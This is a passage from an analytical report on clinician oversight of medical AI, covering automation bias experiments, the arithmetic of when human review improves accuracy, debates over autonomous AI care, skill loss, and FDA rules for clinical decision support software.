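| Cusacovich and colleagues | Extra agreement with a wrong diagnosis when doctors could see it | 17 points, not significant |
| Taib and colleagues | Loss of sensitivity on cancers the software missed | 32 points |

The 7 percent in pathology is lower than the 36 percent in mammography at least partly because its denominator includes all the cases in which the software was right. Suppose the software put 30 percent of the images on the wrong side of the limit, and the pathologists had first placed 70 percent of those correctly. A harmful switch would then have been possible in 21 of every 100 estimates. If it happened in seven of them, the pathologists switched to the software's wrong answer one time in three, about as often as Pesapane's radiologists. The 30 and 70 percent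 are assumptions, but the example shows that the two groups may have behaved in much the same way.

The 36 percent may be too high as a measure of the AI's effect. Some of those radiologists would have chosen the wrong category anyway, as the Spanish doctors often did with their diagnoses. An estimate of how much the device's output changes decisions has to subtract these cases.

How often clinicians are misled also depends on how often the tool is wrong. If they follow 36 percent of wrong suggestions, a tool that is wrong in 30 percent of cases misleads them in about 11 percent of all cases, and a tool that is wrong in 3 percent misleads them in about 1 percent. But the 36 percent might rise as errors become rarer, because clinicians who see an error every few minutes have reason to become suspicious, while those who see one a month may stop checking. A more accurate tool could therefore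 cause fewer errors in total but make each one harder to catch.

The participants and tasks also varied. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations for short primary care cases, whereas 223 dermatologists classifying skin images in an earlier experiment relied mostly on their own judgment. A dermatologist who has seen thousands of moles can check a suggestion at a glance, while someone who cannot check it can do little more than decide whether to trust it. No single percentage can therefore describe automation bias in medicine.

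### Whether explanations help

If clinicians follow bad advice because they can't check it, explaining the advice should help. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and images. One group worked without AI, and the others saw output from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats.

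| Format | Cases in which the model's first diagnosis was right | Gain in radiologists' accuracy over no AI | Wrong first diagnoses that radiologists matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five, each with a short reason | 65% | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The result for the ranked list is surprising because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that radiologists assume a list of five diagnoses is complete, so they choose from it and stop looking for others.

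The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is less certain than it seems, because the model was also right more often in that format. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model's correctness was the same in every format, they found no significant benefit, but this excluded the cases where AI could have made the most difference. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for correctness. The figures on wrong diagnoses come from only four to seven cases per format, and some radiologists may have reached the same wrong diagnosis without the model's help. Even so, the gap between 30 percent and 63 to 80 percent is large enough to count against describing a ranked list as the safe choice.

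Image software usually comes with a heatmap, which colours the areas that contributed most to its output. When the radiologists in Pesapane's study had heatmaps, the share of wrong ratings they followed fell from 36.1 to 17.8 percent. However, the heatmap session always came last, so the radiologists were reading the same examinations for the third time and had more practice with the system. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane writes that heatmaps show which areas the software used but not why, and that they can make a wrong assessment more convincing. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in their review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

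Spitzer and colleagues also mention that a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. A radiologist can still use such an explanation if it contains claims she can check in the image, for example that a lesion has a calcified rim. If she can't check any of the claims, even a fluent explanation gives her no better grounds for judging the answer.

### Recording one's own judgement first

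One way to counter anchoring is to make clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Pesapane recommends this to radiology residents as the easiest protection. Liu and colleagues describe a teaching method, DEFT-AI, in which trainees must state their own reasoning first.

Experiments give weak support for having clinicians decide before they see the AI's output. In Pesapane's own experiment, radiologists who had already made a decision changed it to match a wrong rating in 33.9 percent of manipulated cases, compared with 36.1 percent when the rating came first. In the heart-sound experiment described earlier, physicians who formed their own view first did worse than the others once the AI had become useless. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that wrong feedback reduced X-ray readers' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among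 students, even though all of them had given an answer before seeing it.

Good advice may also be less useful to doctors who have already committed to a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic support in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. The evidence here is mixed too. The X-ray readers gained 13.4 points from correct feedback given after their first answer. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases and then saw a language model's ten most likely diagnoses. The less experienced physicians improved significantly, but when the list did not contain the right disease, physicians often failed to improve or got worse.

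The better argument for recording a clinician's first judgement is that the hospital can then count how often clinicians change their minds after seeing the AI's answer, and how often the change is for the better. Without that record, it can't tell whether a final report that agrees with the AI reflects independent agreement or no thought at all. The record can also reveal changes in confidence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents sometimes kept their rating after seeing the AI's output but changed how confident they were, mostly because they trusted the AI more than their own judgement.

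A case-specific warning may work better than a rule about order. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. About half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light and numerical rating for each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

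Three other language models produced the traffic light, so the physicians were partly overseeing one AI with the help of others. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Three independent models have a good chance of detecting an error that researchers planted in ChatGPT's answer, but they may well miss one that ChatGPT made because the case is misleading. A green light would then make the error more persuasive. The trial doesn't show how often that would happen.

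General training in avoiding bias has also had inconsistent results. Sánchez points out that missing knowledge contributes to diagnostic failures about as much as biased thinking does. A doctor who has never heard of a disease will not think of it by reflecting longer, and an AI suggestion may be the best remedy available to her. This is a reason not to hide the AI's answer from every doctor to counter automation bias.

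### Rankings of treatments

All of these experiments had a correct answer against which the researchers could score the clinicians. A proposed treatment often has none, because the best choice depends on what the patient wants from it. Suppose a device ranks three treatments for an advanced cancer by the score

months of survival − w × months with severe side effects,

where w expresses how bad a month with severe side effects is compared with losing a month of life. The figures are invented.

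| Treatment | Survival | Severe side effects | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive chemotherapy | 30 months | 10 months | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Milder chemotherapy | 26 months | 3 months | 26 | 23 | 17 |
| Supportive care | 20 months | None | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Intensive chemotherapy ranks first if w is below about 0.57, the milder chemotherapy if w is between about 0.57 and 2, and supportive care if w is above 2, even though the medical facts are the same in each case. A manufacturer that ranks treatments by survival alone has set w to 0 for every patient, perhaps without regarding this as a choice. An operating threshold also contains a value judgement, but the judgement in a ranking affects how the patient will live for the next two years.

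The device can also shape the decision by leaving treatments out. If it displays only the two highest scores and w is 0, it doesn't show supportive care, although that would be the best option for a patient with a w of 3. Other treatments may be missing because the developer left them out or because the device's data predate them. An oncologist who knows the field can add what is missing if she thinks of it, so her oversight is at worst impaired. The patient usually can't, and if she sees two kinds of chemotherapy on the screen, she may believe they are her only options.

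### McDougall's argument and the replies

The ethicist Rosalind McDougall discussed this problem in a 2019 article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. Her example was Watson for Oncology, a former IBM system that ranked treatment options for cancer patients. She starts from the ideal of shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient choose a treatment together in light of the patient's goals. A ranking already reflects certain goals, such as living as long as possible. If these are fixed and hidden, the patient's own values do not shape the ranking, and doctor and patient start their conversation from an order that somebody else has set. Medicine would then risk returning to paternalism, with "the computer knows best" replacing "the doctor knows best".

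McDougall wants such systems to be "value-flexible", so that a patient's priorities change the ranking. In the example above, the doctor would discuss side effects with the patient and the device would adjust w. McDougall thinks this could improve on ordinary practice, because it would prompt doctors and patients to talk about values they might otherwise leave unspoken.

In a reply in the same journal, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objected that McDougall treats all AI as machine learning, overlooks how machine learning could make treatment more personal, and confuses evidence-based advice with a decision. The last objection is the most important. Watson only advised, and the oncologist and patient could still choose the third treatment on the list, or none of them.

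A device that only gives advice does leave the clinician with the authority to decide, but the experiments on wrong suggestions make this much less reassuring. Clinicians are also free to reject a wrong mammogram rating, and they often don't. There is some reason to expect treatment rankings to influence them similarly, although none of those experiments tested this. Di Nucci's point about personal treatment is true but does not fully answer McDougall. Data on thousands of similar patients can improve the estimate that a woman will live for 26 months with the milder chemotherapy, but cannot show whether she would give up four of those months for an easier time.

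McDougall answered that she had described both risks and opportunities, and that the outcome depends on how developers design these systems. Jasper Debrabander and Heidi Mertes later argued that a patient's autonomy depends less on who draws up the ranking than on how the system presents it. In their view, a doctor's own ranking can be just as much of a problem if the patient does not understand its basis. This seems right, and it suggests that it would be fairer to compare the device with real oncologists, who also have values and of whom few could state the weight they apply. A device that displays a fixed weight might leave the patient better informed than a doctor who does not disclose one.

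Value-flexible design has its own difficulties. A patient who received her diagnosis yesterday may not know how she feels about ten months of severe side effects, and her answer may change after the first month. If the device starts with w at 1, that number can anchor her judgment, as a suggested category does a radiologist's. A single weight also can't represent a wish to be well enough for a daughter's wedding in June. The doctor would do better to start by presenting all the reasonable options, including supportive care, with their expected results side by side, and to bring up a ranking only after the patient has talked about what matters to her. Asking about her priorities first doesn't reduce accuracy, whereas withholding an AI's diagnosis until the clinician has committed to one may, because the AI's answer may reflect information the clinician doesn't have.

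## When clinician review improves or worsens the result

A clinician who reviews a device's output can correct its mistakes, but she can also overturn outputs that were right. The experiments on automation bias mostly measured how often clinicians follow wrong advice. To judge whether review improves the result, a hospital also needs to know how often clinicians reject good advice and how often the device is wrong.

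### The arithmetic of a review

Suppose a device checks 1,000 patients' scans for a bleed and gets 100 of them wrong. A clinician reviews every answer, corrects 30 of the wrong ones, and mistakenly overturns 45 of the 900 right ones. Her review reduces the number of right answers from 900 to 885, lowering accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, even though she overturned only 1 in 20 of the right answers.

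If the device errs at rate e, and the clinician corrects a share c of its errors and wrongly overturns a share w of its correct outputs, then

change in accuracy = e × c − (1 − e) × w.

In the example, this is 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.05 = −0.015. Review improves accuracy only if c ÷ w is greater than (1 − e) ÷ e, the number of right outputs for every wrong one.

| Device's error rate | Break-even ratio of c to w | Highest tolerable w if c is 30% |
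|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 9 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 19 | 1.6% |
| 2% | 49 | 0.6% |

A more accurate device is therefore harder for a clinician to improve on. If a device is wrong in 2 percent of cases, a clinician who corrects every error will still lower accuracy if she also overturns more than about 2 percent of the right answers.

Telling clinicians to be more sceptical doesn't solve this. If the clinician in the example questions the device twice as readily, so that c rises to 60 percent and w to 10 percent, the loss doubles to 3 points. To reduce the loss, she has to get better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, which is harder than overriding more outputs.

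For a yes-or-no question, the condition means that more than half of the clinician's overrides must be right. In the example, only 30 of 75 were. A hospital can check this by following up only the overrides, but to estimate c, it would have to find the errors that nobody caught.

A reviewer can improve on a device that is more accurate than she is if she overrides it selectively. For example, if the device is right 90 percent of the time and she is right 80 percent of the time, replacing all its answers with her own lowers accuracy to 80 percent. Accuracy may instead rise above 90 percent if she overrides the device only when she has a good reason.

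### Trials of clinicians, AI and both together

In a 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases and scored their diagnostic reasoning. Physicians who could use the language model GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those with only conventional resources scored 74 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it, so the physicians who could use it gained little of its advantage. Part of the gap between those physicians and the model alone may come from inexperience with a new tool, because the researchers wrote the prompt when they tested the model alone, while the physicians had to think of their own questions.

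A newer trial had the opposite result. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 68 students to solve three written cases with or without ChatGPT-4o. Both groups could search the web. Students with the model listed the right diagnosis first in 77.5 percent of cases, compared with 32.4 percent for students without it and 71.6 percent for the model alone.

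The students using the model gave 102 answers, and the model's top suggestion was wrong for 29 of them. The students corrected 14 of those 29 (c = 48 percent) and gave a wrong final diagnosis in 8 of the 73 cases where the model was right (w = 11 percent). The ratio of c to w was 4.4, above the 2.5 needed for a net gain at the model's error rate. Their review added a net 6 correct answers, or 5.9 percentage points.

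All of that gain came from a single case, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. The model usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which by definition begins before age 16. It gave the right diagnosis to only 6 of the 34 students, but 18 of them reached it. In the other two cases, the model was right 67 times out of 68 and the students 61 times. Review therefore improved the result where the model was mostly wrong and worsened it where the model was nearly always right. With a different third case, the students might well have scored lower than the model.

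The students also did worse on the arthritis case than they would have without the model, since 25 of the 34 had the right diagnosis before they saw its answer and 18 did afterwards. Two students asked the model about the age limit and kept their correct answer. Roemer and colleagues also found that confidence predicted correct diagnoses among students without the model, but not once students had used it. If a reviewer intervenes only when she feels sure, her confidence needs to predict whether she is right.

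Brodeur and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1 model on the records of 76 real emergency patients. At triage, it gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1 percent of cases, compared with 55.3 percent for physicians. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey points out that the task was to give a blinded second opinion, not to make decisions in real time. Narang (2026) adds that an exact diagnosis may matter less for the triage and immediate management decisions that emergency doctors often have to make. Adam Rodman, one of the study's researchers, told Narang that the model's performance holds up with real clinical data, but that this does not show deploying it would make a difference to patients.

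### Microsoft's MAI-DxO

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a much larger comparison in *Science*. Their system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), simulates a panel of medical experts. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes how it selects questions for the patient, orders tests based on the answers and keeps updating its hypotheses, whereas most medical AI receives all the findings at once.

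The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 emergency admission records into interactive exercises. According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), physicians and MAI-DxO both began with limited information and could request more. One AI system supplied the requested information from the original records, and another compared the final diagnoses with the documented ones. The table lists these results alongside those of the other trials. The figures from Goh and colleagues are reasoning scores, and the rest are shares of correct diagnoses.

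| Comparison | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, written cases | 74% | About 90% | 76% |
| Roemer and colleagues, students | 32.4% | 71.6% | 77.5% |
| Brodeur and colleagues, triage | 55.3% | 67.1% | Not tested |
| MAI-DxO, difficult cases | 36.1% | 83.2% | Not reported |
| MAI-DxO, emergency cases | 46.8% | 80.3% | Not reported |

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians scored 36 percent on the difficult cases with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them, and that the researchers did not test teams of specialists. A generalist who met such a patient would normally ask a specialist for help. The emergency cases are a fairer test, and on those the gap between the AI and the physicians was 34 points instead of 47. An AI grader might also give higher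 scores to answers worded like a language model's, but that could hardly explain either gap.

These figures compare MAI-DxO with physicians who worked without it, so they don't measure how often a reviewer would correct a wrong diagnosis (c) or overturn a right one (w). Because MAI-DxO misdiagnosed 16.8 percent of the difficult cases, a reviewer would improve the result only if she were more than about five times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to overturn a right one. A physician who solves 36 percent of such cases alone could do this only by intervening rarely and for a specific reason.

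The error rate also depends on when the clinician steps in. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a test of 21 general-purpose language models on 29 standard cases. All the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time, but they did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses. A doctor may therefore have more to correct early in a case, when several diagnoses are still possible, than at the end.

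Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. This will show whether the system remains accurate with real patients. To measure the effect of review, the study would need another group in which physicians see the system's answer and can change it.

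### The argument for leaving physicians out

The strongest claim against review came in August 2026 from Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Their *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argues that for five cognitive tasks, AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians with or without AI. The tasks are getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines and managing chronic diseases. They expect such AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

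The first of the argument's two steps is that AI already equals or beats physicians at these tasks. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reviews the evidence. In one comparison, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9 percent of a subset of 302. In a 2023 randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

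The second step in the argument is that a physician's review worsens the results when the AI is better than the physician. The paper cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. Combining humans and AI improved results when humans alone outperformed AI alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that physicians with AI did no better than AI alone. The paper attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. In the formula, algorithm aversion raises w, whereas automation bias lowers c. A clinician can have both biases, as the ScreenTrustCAD radiologists may have when they dismissed most of the software's warnings.

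Two of the authors, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, could profit if insurers and regulators accepted care without physicians. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai Health and OpenAI. Their financial interest is a good reason to check the evidence closely, but it does not show that the evidence is wrong.

The second step is weaker. A reviewer who is less accurate than the model can still improve the result. The students in Marburg would have done far worse than the model on their own, but they did better than it when they used it, because they sometimes knew something that exposed its mistake, such as an age limit. If the AI is more accurate than a physician in every kind of case she can recognise, most of her overrides will be wrong, and she should not override it. That may soon be true of adjusting insulin, where the next glucose readings show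 who was right. It seems less likely for an emergency patient whom the physician has examined and the AI hasn't.

The authors also compare medicine to chess, in which computers alone had overtaken the best teams of humans and computers by 2017. A chess computer, however, has all the information about the game position, so its human partner has none to add. According to Medical Economics, they acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that a few recent studies still found physicians equal or superior, for example with atypical cases.

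### The American Medical Association's reply

The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, rejected the essay's conclusion. "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop," he said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, and he doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. He also questioned whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. The AMA and the Digital Medicine Society wrote a new framework for physicians and AI that lists human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of technology as duties that will remain. The AMA, too, has an interest in the outcome, since it represents physicians.

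Much of this reply does not address the essay's point. A patient with chest pain may prefer a human doctor and still get a less accurate diagnosis from one. Human connection also doesn't justify letting the doctor override the AI, because she could sit with the patient and explain the AI's diagnosis without being able to change it.

Whyte's better argument, reported in eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, is that medicine is more than a collection of tasks. Sumant Ranji, a physician, gives a more specific reason for caution in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians*. He draws on the history of quality improvement in medicine and on Donabedian's triad, which separates the structure of care, its processes and its outcomes. The five tasks in the essay are mostly processes. An AI can prescribe the drug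 that the guidelines recommend without helping a patient who can't afford it or soon stops taking it. Physicians' prescriptions have the same limitation, so this is a reason to compare outcomes, not to assume that physicians produce better ones.

### What average accuracy leaves out

The formula counts every error equally, although some do far more harm than others. Let H be the average harm of the errors the clinician corrects, and h the average harm of those she introduces. Review then prevents more harm than it causes if

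e × c × H > (1 − e) × w × h.

In the first example, where she corrected 30 errors and introduced 45, review is worthwhile if H is more than 1.5 times h.

In the skin cancer service that Earnshaw and colleagues studied, 4 of the 80 patients whom dermatologists called in against the software's advice had cancer. If the other 76 had nothing serious, only 5 percent of the overrides were right, and the review made decisions less accurate. It still reduced overall harm if missing one of those cancers is more than 19 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment.

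Clinicians may catch rare and severe AI errors, but they may also overturn a correct warning about a disease they have never seen. AI can make mistakes that would astonish a specialist. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) describes a test in which five leading language models interpreted a head CT. One mistook a stroke caused by a blocked artery for a bleed and placed it on the wrong side of the brain. A doctor who believed it would withhold treatment to dissolve or remove the clot. The test used a single scan, so it provides little evidence of how often such errors happen.

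A change in patients or equipment can make a harmful review useful. Suppose a device has an error rate of 2 percent, and the clinician corrects 30 percent of its errors and overturns 1 percent of its right answers. Review then lowers accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points. If a new scanner or a different mix of patients raises the error rate to 10 percent, the same review raises accuracy by 2.1 points. Review would improve accuracy overall if such conditions held more than about 15 percent of the time. Toma and Yusupov cite a review in which most radiology algorithms lost some accuracy on outside data, and the loss was often large enough to matter clinically. But clinicians may not keep correcting the same share of errors during such a change. In the heart-sound experiment, few physicians noticed that the AI was failing, so regular monitoring may offer better protection than review of every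 case.

Software can also flag patients who differ from those in the training data, as Toma and Yusupov suggest, and clinicians could review only these patients. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients in the first example are unusual in this way and account for 40 of the device's 100 errors. If c and w stay the same, a clinician who reviews only those 100 patients corrects 12 errors and introduces 3. This raises accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, whereas reviewing all 1,000 patients lowers it by 1.5.

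Clinicians sometimes have information that the device lacks. An emergency doctor may see a patient flinch when she presses on his abdomen, or hear from his daughter that he stopped taking his tablets. Overrides based on such facts are much more likely to be right than overrides based on a second look at the same data. In the MAI-DxO experiment, the physicians got all their information from the records, which allowed a clean comparison of reasoning but removed this advantage. The advantage may shrink if devices can question patients themselves. Google's AMIE system could not examine anyone, but in 159 simulated consultations cited by Medical Economics, physicians rated its ability to draw out the patient's complaint favourably in 97 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for human physicians.

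Scores for treatment decisions can also count a good override as an error. If researchers define the correct treatment as the one guidelines recommend, a doctor who stops chemotherapy because her patient wants to spend the summer at home is counted as overturning a correct output, which raises w. A doctor who listens closely to her patients may therefore score poorly as a reviewer.

### Whether clinicians lose the skill to review

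Someone who relies on a device every day may become worse at noticing its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. From then on, the centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without AI, according to The Hospitalist. The study compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before and the three months after the introduction.

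Medical Brief reports that, among 1,443 patients, the share with at least one adenoma detected fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The drop was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates, although the researchers had expected experienced doctors to be less affected.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, describes the research as observational. Scimex notes that the researchers stressed the limits of this design. The centres randomised patients only after the AI arrived, so the earlier and later groups may have differed in ways the analysis did not capture. Doctors may also have been busier in the second period. The larger drop at the best centres could be partly a statistical effect, because a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do less well in the next three even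 if nothing else changes.

Even if the AI caused the drop, three months is a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have become used to a program that marks polyps and searched less carefully when it was off. Less careful searching would be just as dangerous for those patients, but easier to reverse than a lost skill.

The researchers measured how well doctors work without AI, not how well they correct it, so the result is only indirect evidence about c. If c fell by a fifth in the first example, from 30 to 24 percent, the loss from review would grow from 1.5 to 2.1 points. If w also fell by a fifth because doctors became less inclined to contradict the device, the loss would instead shrink to 1.2 points. Where review improves accuracy, the same change would reduce the benefit. A hospital that measured c and w when it installed a device can't assume that the values are the same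 two years later.

The *JAMA* essay treats skill loss as another reason to expect AI to perform better alone. Toma and Yusupov draw nearly the opposite conclusion, warning that automating routine cases leaves clinicians with only the hardest diagnoses while their expertise declines. The right response depends on whether the hospital still needs the skill. A colonoscopy centre does, because a doctor has to guide the camera and remove the polyps, and because the software will sometimes be unavailable. It could keep doing a random share of its examinations without AI, which would give doctors practice and show whether their detection rate was falling. Patients in those examinations would miss any benefit from the AI, so the share should be no larger than the centre needs to detect a decline.

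## How US and EU law separate support from decision

Only measurement can show whether a clinician's review of a particular device improves the result. US law nevertheless exempts some software from regulation as a medical device on the ground that a clinician can check it. EU law has no such exemption and will instead require manufacturers and hospitals to make the clinician's check possible. Both systems rely heavily on the manufacturer's stated purpose for a product, though each also has rules based on what the product does in practice.

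### The four US criteria

In the United States, software intended for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device, and many devices need FDA clearance or approval before sale. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from an instrument such as a heart monitor.
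2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that its maker does not intend her to rely primarily on them.

The first criterion keeps most of the devices described so far under FDA regulation, however carefully a clinician checks them, because mammography software, CT noise reduction and the stroke alert all analyse images. The exemption matters mainly for software that works on written records, such as many risk scores and treatment rankings. Even there, the FDA acknowledges a continuum between medical information, such as a single blood glucose result, and a pattern, such as repeated readings from a continuous monitor.

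The third criterion limits the exemption to software for professionals, so an app that a diabetic patient uses to calculate insulin doses is still a device. The government can withdraw the exemption from a particular function if it finds the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, but it must first give notice and allow time for comment.

### The FDA's guidance of January 2026

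The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the criteria. The guidance, issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January, does not bind the agency or developers. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented it as a way to cut unnecessary regulation, but the law firm Covington sees no fundamental shift because most of the FDA's earlier policies remain.

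The clearest change affects software that gives a single recommendation. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA read the third criterion as requiring a list of options, so a program that named one drug was a device even if only one drug made sense. The agency still holds that a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction fails this criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. For example, a program may now recommend one antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

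Such a program is still legally a device, and the FDA could change its policy without asking Congress. Covington also notes that the guidance does not define "clinically appropriate". The developer must first judge what is clinically appropriate, and the user cannot see how well it did so. If two antibiotics would suit the patient equally well, the program falls outside the policy, but the doctor still sees the same single name. Still, the old preference for lists was not a strong safeguard, since the radiologists who saw GPT-4's ranked lists matched more of its wrong first diagnoses than those who saw one answer.

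The FDA illustrates the limits of its new policy with pairs of similar programs.

| Task | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | FDA keeps its oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular risk | Predicts future events | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Back pain | Recommends a care pathway for chronic pain | Does so for acute pain after an injury |
| Lung transplant | Estimates the risk of death within 90 days and one year | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements |
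| Radiology report | Drafts a summary and diagnosis from the radiologist's findings | Also analyses the image |
| Antibiotic choice | Uses symptoms and treatment history | Also analyses spectroscopy data |

Both cardiovascular programs use the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and blood level of BNP, a substance that rises when the heart is under strain. Suppose the first estimates that a 58-year-old man has a 12 percent risk of a heart attack over ten years. His doctor can read the studies behind the figure before his next appointment, order more tests and discuss treatment with him. If the second program estimates a 12 percent risk by tomorrow, she has to decide now whether to admit him. The FDA reasons that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, so software for such decisions fails the fourth criterion.

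Software used for urgent decisions can count as a device even if it doesn't analyse images. One of the FDA's examples is an algorithm that uses a radiologist's written findings to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre. Another detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the patient's record and raises an alarm. The FDA considers both to be devices, although hospitals that build their own risk scores often do so without regulation.

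The guidance gives no cutoff for when a decision becomes time-critical. Its examples leave a gap between 24 hours and 90 days, so the developer of a 30-day risk score would have to guess whether it qualifies. Even when a prediction concerns the distant future, the doctor may not have time to check it. If she has eight minutes for each patient, she may well act on a ten-year risk without opening any of the studies.

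### What independent review requires

For software that does not support urgent decisions, the fourth criterion depends mostly on what the developer discloses. The FDA recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, list the required data, and explain in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The output should also identify missing or unexpected patient data.

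The guidance describes two programs that rank treatments using outcomes from a database of clinical studies. The first ranks cancer drugs. It can be exempt because it gives the oncologist the full study reports, summarises how strong each study is and identifies those that best match her patient. The second ranks treatments for depression. It is a device because it does not provide the full reports or identify the studies that best match the patient, which would leave a psychiatrist little basis for disputing the ranking.

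A third example, closer to a typical machine-learning product, is a program that proposes follow-up after a mammogram based on the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The FDA considers it a device because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about whether the development and validation data were independent, and does not explain which variables most influenced the recommendation. A risk score based on patterns that nobody can put into words would probably fail on the last point, even if it used only data from the patient's record.

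Language models are harder to classify. A model can cite a guideline that the doctor can read, but it may not have used that guideline to reach its recommendation. Such a model might pass if "basis" means published evidence that supports the recommendation, but it probably can't if "basis" means the steps that led from this patient's data to the recommendation. The guidance mentions machine learning only in passing, as one possible method, and Covington notes that the guidance leaves open how the FDA will regulate products such as chatbots for clinicians.

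### An exemption that relies on the clinician's check

Under the fourth criterion, software can avoid FDA review because a clinician is supposed to check it, but the clinician then has no assurance from the FDA that anyone has tested it. Suppose an exempt program recommends the wrong treatment for 10 of every 100 patients. If doctors catch 30 percent of its errors, 7 patients get the wrong treatment. If FDA review had led the developer to halve the error rate, the number would be 3.5. The exemption leads to more wrong treatments unless doctors catch every error or review would not have improved the software.

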